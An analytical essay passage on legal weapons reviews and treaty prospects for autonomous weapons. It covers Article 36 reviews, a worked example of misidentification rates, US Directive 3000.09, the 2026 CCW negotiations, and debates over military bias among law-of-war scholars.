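Reviewers have traditionally judged a weapon in its normal use and presumed that the operator would obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Jevglevskaja argues that this presumption fails for autonomous weapons, because the operator may not know when or where the system will strike. Reviewers therefore have to answer questions that a commander's legal adviser used to answer before each attack.

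Camilla Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, thinks it is past time to stop discussing a ban and work out how to use these weapons lawfully. Armies already restrict their soldiers with target lists, no-strike lists and rules of engagement, and in *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022) Cooper proposes programming the same restrictions into the weapons. If a bridge is a lawful target only because enemy troops will soon cross it, the permission to attack it should expire. Rules of engagement could limit attacks on people to those who are unambiguously attacking one's own forces. If an unidentified person came within the munition's effects radius, the system would cancel the attack. As in Schmitt's proposal, commanders would make the value judgements in advance.

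These controls are close to the limits on target, time and place that the ICRC wants in a treaty, but Cooper leaves them to each armed force. The controls don't remove the problem of recognition, since a system that cancels attacks when civilians appear must first detect the civilians. Cooper accepts that a review should stop any system whose results people can no longer predict.

Predictions about a machine require test evidence. In *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, the US delegation recommended that reviewers use realistic tests to understand a weapon's likely effects in different operational contexts. Test results go out of date if the system continues to learn. Jevglevskaja would let a legal adviser near the front approve small software updates that keep the system's behaviour within the scope of the earlier review. For larger changes, that adviser may lack both the manufacturer's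 documentation and access to people who understand the algorithms.

Meier would delegate more reviews to lawyers at the tactical and operational levels, with help from the specialists. At present a senior lawyer in the Pentagon reviews each service's weapons, while soldiers at the front in Ukraine fit new explosives to drones that cost less than $1,000. Meier fears that troops will receive weapons nobody has reviewed. Delegation makes sense for a new grenade on a familiar drone, where the lawyer can see what has changed, but it makes less sense for a retrained target-recognition model, because the change may only show up in thousands of test results.

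A software update can even change a weapon's legal category. Khachatryan discusses Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft that the American company Anduril designed to fly with crewed fighters. In one passage a person must authorise each attack, while in another the aircraft may attack unless a person vetoes it. Only the second version would be an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions, and an update could turn the first into the second without altering the airframe.

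### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system searches for military vehicles on a busy road with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles. In tests, it detected 95% of military vehicles and misidentified 2% of civilian ones as military. At those rates, it will select 19 military vehicles (95% of 20) and about 20 civilian ones (2% of 980), so about half of its selections will be wrong even though both test scores look good.

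The same system then searches an area behind the enemy's front line, where 900 of 1,000 vehicles are military:

| Setting | Military vehicles selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Military share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road: 20 military, 980 civilian | 19 | about 20 | about 49% |
| Behind the front line: 900 military, 100 civilian | 855 | 2 | about 99.8% |

There are fewer civilian vehicles for the system to misidentify, but the system itself has not improved. If *p* is the proportion of military vehicles in the area, the military share of its selections is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)), which falls steeply as *p* becomes small.

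On the busy road, a vehicle the system selects is about as likely as not to be civilian. An attacker who must treat doubtful targets as civilian could not reasonably rely on such a selection, so a reviewer should refuse approval for unsupervised attacks there. Behind the front line, the same scores could support approval but would not settle the matter, because IHL sets no percentage at which an attack becomes lawful, and one of the two civilian vehicles might be a full bus. The reviewer could also allow the system on the busy road as an aid to a person who examines each of the roughly 39 selections, provided that person has the time and information to reject the wrong ones.

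For 95% of its selections on the busy road to be military, the system could misidentify only about one of the 980 civilian vehicles, so its error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, testers would need to see the system classify about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a mistake, and they would need to repeat the test after any update that might affect recognition. This assumes that the test vehicles resemble the ones on the road. If the tests contained no tractors and the region is full of them, the true error rate could be far higher, and the system could make the same mistake every time.

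### The American directive

Apart from some exempt categories, autonomous weapons in the United States must pass a special review, in addition to the legal one, before development and again before fielding. This rule comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised the other safeguards, which require systems to work as intended, stay within geographical limits, let people stop them, and resist enemy manipulation.

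The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate". *LAWS Need Laws*, an article in a University of Maine law journal, criticises the directive for dealing with distinction mainly through safety features and testing, and suggests an explicit requirement to consider the law of war's principles. The separate legal review partly answers this criticism because it covers those principles, but the engineers and lawyers then need to work from the same test results.

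The Pentagon has been under pressure since 2025 to field weapons more quickly. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to buy and field small drones faster. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also requires annual reviews after that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promised systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Gallego worried about the memorandum's other aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if it shortened testing. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*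 (2026), Noah Tan argued for tightening the directive's definitions rather than starting again.

The deadline fell in early September. There is no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

Congress may make the directive's review process a legal requirement. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so, according to Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. Reviewers would find the incident data especially useful, because it would show whether error rates in the field match those from the test range.

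### Objections and replies

Most parties to the Protocol have no known review procedure, more than 45 years after it came into force. Liivoja thinks this gave supporters of a ban good reason to doubt reviews in the GGE's early years. Defenders of reviews reply that practice is improving. Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, France has issued instructions, and Liivoja thinks the GGE's debates helped to revive interest. Jevglevskaja adds that a state able to develop or buy such weapons should also have the means to review them. That is a fair demand, but it does not show that states will meet it, and reviews can hardly replace a prohibition in countries that don't conduct them.

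Secrecy makes it difficult to judge even the states that review their weapons. Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the review under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The best answer to this problem comes from the Netherlands. *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024), by J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the secretary of the Dutch review commission, describes how the commission reexamined its old opinions and in 2020 advised the defence minister to release almost all of them. The ministry now publishes new opinions whenever it can. It blacks out sensitive passages, and classified details can go into a separate annex. Boddens Hosang found that the benefits of publishing far outweighed the concerns.

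The Dutch example shows that reviews need not be entirely secret, but it is weaker evidence that reviews of autonomous weapons can be made public. Boddens Hosang argues that reviews deal with the weapons an army has, which is usually less sensitive than how it uses them in a particular operation. If Jevglevskaja is right, a review of an autonomous weapon must also cover the circumstances of use, including those in which the system fails, and that information would be useful to an enemy.

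Secrecy can also hinder reviews of weapons bought from allies. Khachatryan notes that a European state buying Fury must review it under Article 36, but American export controls and Anduril's trade secrets may keep its lawyers from examining the software. The state would then have to trust the seller's assurances or refuse the aircraft.

States also judge their own weapons, and Liivoja acknowledges that their differing interpretations of the law affect the results. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski offer a partial remedy in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). They studied submissions on reviews by governments and some organisations between 2013 and 2023, and found six recurring themes, including the independence of reviewers, information sharing and the changes that should trigger a new review. Officials and outside experts discussed the findings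 in Sydney in 2023 and produced 30 elements of possible good practice. Khachatryan reports support for a joint NATO review body, which would at least let governments see how others interpret the law. Neither proposal would let an outsider overrule a government's approval of its own weapon.

Self-review also depends on staff and money that a government can withhold. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Natalie Oliverio (2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. Neither office conducts the legal reviews, but the lawyers who do cannot assess a weapon's error rate unless someone has measured it.

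A weapons review cannot resolve the moral objection to machines that kill people. Cooper calls the ethics of attacking people with such systems "a different question", and leaves it to commanders and politicians to add limits after the legal review. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the possibility that strict compliance with IHL could make autonomous weapons incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind that law. A reviewer may reject a lawful weapon on that ground only if the government has made it part of the test.

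### Reviews alongside a treaty

Liivoja calls the opposition between reviews and new rules "a false one". A review applies whatever law binds the state, so a new treaty would add to the rules that reviewers apply. If states agreed to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, somebody would have to determine whether a given system was unpredictable, and Liivoja thinks the ban would have little effect without effective national reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski also consider reviews necessary with or without a treaty, but say that reviews would not solve every problem.

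The opposition between reviews and prohibition arose from diplomacy. In the GGE's early years, the states that spoke most about reviews also rejected any binding measure, and their opponents came to see the procedure as an excuse to avoid one. The group has since agreed on reviews by consensus. One of its 2019 guiding principles repeats the substance of Article 36 in words that non-parties can accept, and its 2023 report lists factors a review should consider, including technical performance, intended use and types of target. Liivoja complains that the ICRC's advocacy of new prohibitions has overshadowed its role as guardian of the existing law. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Liivoja's own argument, since the ICRC promotes reviews and new rules together.

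Reviews do not need a treaty to work, but they leave each government to decide how much error it will accept. Two governments could read the same test results for the busy road and disagree about whether to approve the system for unsupervised use. A treaty could narrow that disagreement by fixing some of the conditions in advance. If it prohibited systems that target people, for example, it would turn the moral objection into a legal test. The reviewer would check whether a system's target profiles represented people and, if they did, would not have to decide whether the system was accurate enough.

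## Whether a treaty could work, and the charge of military bias

A treaty could narrow the disagreement between governments only if they signed it and complied with it. Sean Watts, who now directs the Lieber Institute, has studied when governments do that. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Watts reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from the medieval crossbow to the cluster bomb, to find which features of the weapons were associated with success or failure. Watts was then a professor at Creighton University and an Army reserve lawyer, and presented the views as personal. In 2020, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy of West Point applied Watts's scheme to autonomous weapons.

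### Six traits

Watts thought the law's general principles, such as the ban on unnecessary suffering, remained the best guide to whether states would regulate a weapon. But these principles did not explain enough, so Watts added six traits.

| Trait | Watts on past weapons | Reeves and colleagues on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches otherwise inaccessible enemies or wins wars. They restricted poison gas after it failed to win the First World War. | Counts against regulation. The weapons may react faster, operate for longer, spare troops and work where communications fail. |
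| Novelty | Mixed. Armies accept weapons with a familiar ancestry more readily, but early attempts to regulate nuclear weapons failed. | Unclear. |
| Deployment | States accept limits more easily before they field a weapon. Widely fielded weapons resist bans for a long time. | Depends on the definition and on timing, because many states already have defensive systems. |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons whose wounds field hospitals can treat tend to escape regulation. States did ban fragments that X-rays cannot detect. | Does not favour regulation, because the wounds would come from ordinary munitions. |
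| Disruptiveness | Attempts to ban weapons that upset the military order have nearly always failed. | May favour rules on sale and transfer, to keep the weapons from armed groups and rogue states. |
| Notoriety | Campaigns can make even effective, widely fielded weapons open to regulation, as with landmines. | Favours regulation, although public opinion depends on context. |

Reeves and colleagues concluded that attempts to regulate autonomous weapons might fail. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) had also thought it unlikely that states would soon accept either a specific regulation or a pre-emptive ban, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. This reasoning fits poorly with his 2015 scheme, in which he found weapons of doubtful effectiveness fairly easy to regulate. Perhaps states will give up a weapon they know to be ineffective but are reluctant to give up one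 they have not tried. If so, hardly any new weapon could count as easy to regulate because its effectiveness is in doubt.

Disruptiveness is also hard to interpret. Watts treats it as a strong sign that regulation will fail, while Reeves and colleagues read the same history as showing that strong powers are willing to regulate weapons that threaten their position. Both can be right, since the threat submarines posed to British naval supremacy gave Britain a reason to want them banned and weaker navies a reason to keep them.

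Watts conceded that politics, culture, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon itself, and that limits on a weapon's use may work even where a ban would not. Reeves and colleagues added two caveats. Most of Watts's cases were attempts at a complete ban, but a legal framework seemed more likely for autonomous weapons. Watts also studied single weapons, whereas the term "autonomous weapons" covers aircraft, missile defences and much else.

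Those caveats matter more now that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both want to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. The traits could lead to different conclusions about a gun that defends a ship and a drone that hunts infantry. Watts also drew the traits from the history they are supposed to explain, so their fit with that history is a weak test of them.

### The blinding-laser precedent

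In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties, including many significant military powers. Reeves and colleagues cite it as a successful pre-emptive ban, but treat such bans as exceptions.

The ban on blinding lasers took a long time. Sweden proposed one at the original CCW negotiations, but other states rejected it. Some doubted that blinding a soldier counted as unnecessary suffering, and others feared a ban would affect the lasers that armies use to measure range and mark targets. The United States resisted regulation until 1995. At the time of the conference, the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapon systems in development, although Watts thinks such programmes were mainly meant to target optical sensors.

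Watts offers several explanations for the eventual agreement. Blinding lasers added little to what armies could already do with other direct-fire weapons, and medicine could not restore the victims' sight. The negotiators also found wording that did not restrict other military lasers.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could be as narrow as the laser protocol, which left range-finders lawful. The ICRC's proposed ban on systems that target people would still allow missile defences and anti-tank weapons. The comparison is weaker on military effectiveness, because a drone that can still find soldiers after jamming has cut its radio link gives an army an advantage over a remotely piloted one. The timing is also worse, since forces in Ukraine have reportedly used autonomous drones to kill. The laser precedent does show that a major power can oppose a ban for years and then change its position.

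### Inside or outside the CCW

Cox's post for the Lieber Institute's Articles of War also argued on strategic grounds that the United States and every other state that invests heavily in its armed forces, "ally and competitor alike", should resist any treaty process outside the CCW, even one parallel to it. Cox wrote that a separate treaty might collect many signatures, but would lack international consensus and be unlikely to outlaw the weapons in practice.

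This is a prediction and a piece of advice, and the advice doesn't follow from the prediction alone. If a treaty without the main military powers would change nothing, those powers would have little reason to resist it, but they do have a reason if it could create difficulties for them. The Ottawa Convention on landmines, for example, forbids its members to assist anyone in activities it prohibits, which can complicate joint operations with an ally that still uses mines.

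Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic took the opposite view in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*. They argued that if the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate, an independent process might be the most inclusive and efficient alternative. The process would be inclusive in that no single state could veto it, but the resulting treaty would hardly be inclusive if the main producers refused to join. Cox replied that "efficiency" meant progress towards a ban on systems that target humans. That is true, and it is a reasonable measure for anyone who wants such a ban.

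Amnesty International has also called for an external process, citing the breakthroughs on landmines and cluster munitions. Both campaigns produced treaties with wide membership, but Watts notes that the United States, Russia and China have been especially resistant to the prohibitions. There is some evidence that a treaty can influence states outside it. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the Ottawa Convention, announced that it would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines. A treaty's influence can also fade, as it did in 2025 when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the convention because of the threat from Russia.

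A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than one on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but whether a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks may depend on a software setting. Reeves and colleagues expected the United States to be particularly unwilling to accept limits if it thought its adversaries would break them.

### The tests of 2026

The GGE's latest round of work was a fair test of the CCW. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair proposed a draft in 2024 and revised it with the delegations for more than two years. In a United Nations transcript, the chair says the draft moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technological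 detail.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Reeves and colleagues had doubted that regulation was possible without a shared definition, and Cox had called the lack of one perhaps the biggest obstacle to useful discussion. Agreement on this description therefore counts in favour of the CCW.

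The definition still leaves unclear which equipment it covers. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text only requires them to operate together. The old wording would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that under the new wording, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a weapons review because it could feed information into an autonomous attack. The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing.

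The text also lost much of its content in the effort to reach consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethics or the design and development of weapons. It covers only IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law, and it drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It keeps the statement that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and it keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

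*How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a post the Lieber Institute published on Articles of War, defends the report even though the text adds little to existing IHL. The extra time is useful if governments use it for the testing and research that Nasu called for in 2021. Armies can also use it to buy the weapons, which, according to Watts, makes a ban harder to achieve. Reeves and colleagues warned that states may have only a short time before a technology becomes cheap and widely available. They cited the Islamic State group, which used modified commercial drones to carry out between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month in Iraq and Syria in 2017.

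Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55%. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98. The counts of 76 and 98 measure different things, because a state can support binding rules in principle without accepting this text or this forum as the place to start.

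The majority did not get the negotiations it wanted. Early on 21 November, the parties reached a compromise that gives them two years to propose binding or optional regulations, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia in particular. Some negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament diplomacy could still work.

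Cox was right that the main military powers would not accept binding rules soon. There is less evidence that patience inside the CCW will persuade them, since three years of technical work and a large majority did not produce a commitment to a treaty. That outcome supports the campaign's complaint that the consensus rule lets a few states block the rest. Whether an independent treaty would do better is untested, because nobody has negotiated one. Such a treaty could bind willing states, including some that supply parts or host allied forces, but it would not bind Russia or the United States.

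### The charge of bias

The dispute over forums leads to a more personal accusation, that military lawyers judge law by whether armed forces will accept it. David Luban, a philosopher of law at Georgetown University, described the underlying difference in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013). He wrote that military lawyers start from military necessity and assume that the law must accommodate it, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and human rights. The two groups also disagree about which sources and methods count, so quoting a treaty often does not settle an argument between them.

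Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, draws a sharper contrast between pursuing military superiority and respecting the rule of law. She supports a ban in *Banning autonomous weapons* (2023).

Neither Luban's criticism of a profession nor O'Connell's criticism of the wider debate specifically assesses the Lieber Institute. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic have responded to Schmitt, who is linked to the institute, but their responses address particular points of law and battlefield practice, such as his desert example. Whether the charge of military bias applies to the institute depends on what its scholars and contributors write.

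Cox's post fits the charge of military bias well. Cox contrasts the ICRC's view that the central purpose of the law of war is to limit suffering with the US Defense Department manual's view that military necessity underlies central parts of the law. The manual defines military necessity as justifying all measures that are needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently and that the law of war does not prohibit. From that perspective, Cox writes, it is reasonable to pursue autonomous weapons that attack people as well as objects. But the definition takes the list of prohibitions as given, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to add another one.

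The charge of military bias fits Watts less well. Calling a weapon "regulation-resistant" predicts that states will resist rules on it, not that they are right to. Watts presents the traits that make a weapon resistant as a guide to where people who want new rules should focus their effort, and says that patient lobbying can overcome some kinds of resistance. Reeves and colleagues come closer to the attitude critics complain of when they suppose that an agreement would need to be based on existing law to win the widest support. But this is still advice about getting signatures, and it would become bias if they also assumed that the rule with the most signatures was the best one.

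### The replies

The replies come from individual writers and from the way the forum works, and none of them is a formal statement by the institute.

One reply to the charge of military bias is that people who have used weapons can spot a rule that would fail in practice. Watts notes that officers took an active part in the conferences that produced much of the law of war, and that delegates gave their views great weight. Cox, who has served in combat arms as well as in military law, wants to classify autonomous weapons by their purpose, how autonomous they can be, what that autonomy contributes and how engineers programmed it. This is more precise than asking only how far a human is involved. But experience of using a weapon doesn't settle how much risk civilians should bear, or whether a machine should kill people at all.

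Writers such as Reeves and colleagues also state that they speak only for themselves. This disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for their opinions, but it doesn't rule out military bias, because a lawyer can be entirely independent of the chain of command and still have learned in the Army which considerations come first.

Published dissent is better evidence of whether the institute is open to critics. Articles of War has published Perrin and Zamani's call for a treaty, and a post on Israel's use of AI and facial recognition in Gaza whose title refers to "the erosion of civilian protection". Watts's 2015 article thanks Bonnie Docherty, who wrote Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, for comments on a draft. These examples suggest that critics aren't shut out, though they don't show how often each side gets published. Criticism of the case against autonomous weapons also comes from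 outside the armed forces. Kevin Jon Heller, an academic international lawyer, argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, though psychological research gives little reason to believe such soldiers exist.

Cox responds by quoting Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot. She complained of emotional rhetoric and a lack of technical literacy in the debate, which activist organisations made worse when they "use fear to drive exposure and funding". This is also an accusation of bias, and it has the same weakness as the one against military lawyers, because a campaign that raises money by frightening people may still be right that the weapon is dangerous.

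### Motives and evidence

Military training may explain why a lawyer finds existing law adequate, but it doesn't show that the lawyer is wrong. Readers can check Schmitt's claim that the duty to take precautions covers autonomous weapons against the text of Article 57, regardless of who employs him. On the campaign's side, O'Connell argues that people can find out how an AI system that learns will behave only through trial and error, which for a weapon means seeing whom it harms. That is a claim about engineering, and readers can also test it without asking why O'Connell wants a ban.

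Motives matter more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Reeves and colleagues rely partly on the US government's position that autonomous weapons could aim more accurately and spare civilians. The government wants to keep the weapons and does not publish its reviews of them, so readers should give its position less weight than published test results. They should be equally careful with a campaign's account of a battlefield incident that nobody else has confirmed.

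The forecast that a treaty would fail needs particular care, because a refusal by the United States to join would be one of the main reasons for the failure. American lawyers can reasonably predict that refusal, but when they advise their own government, they cannot also use it as an independent reason for it to refuse.
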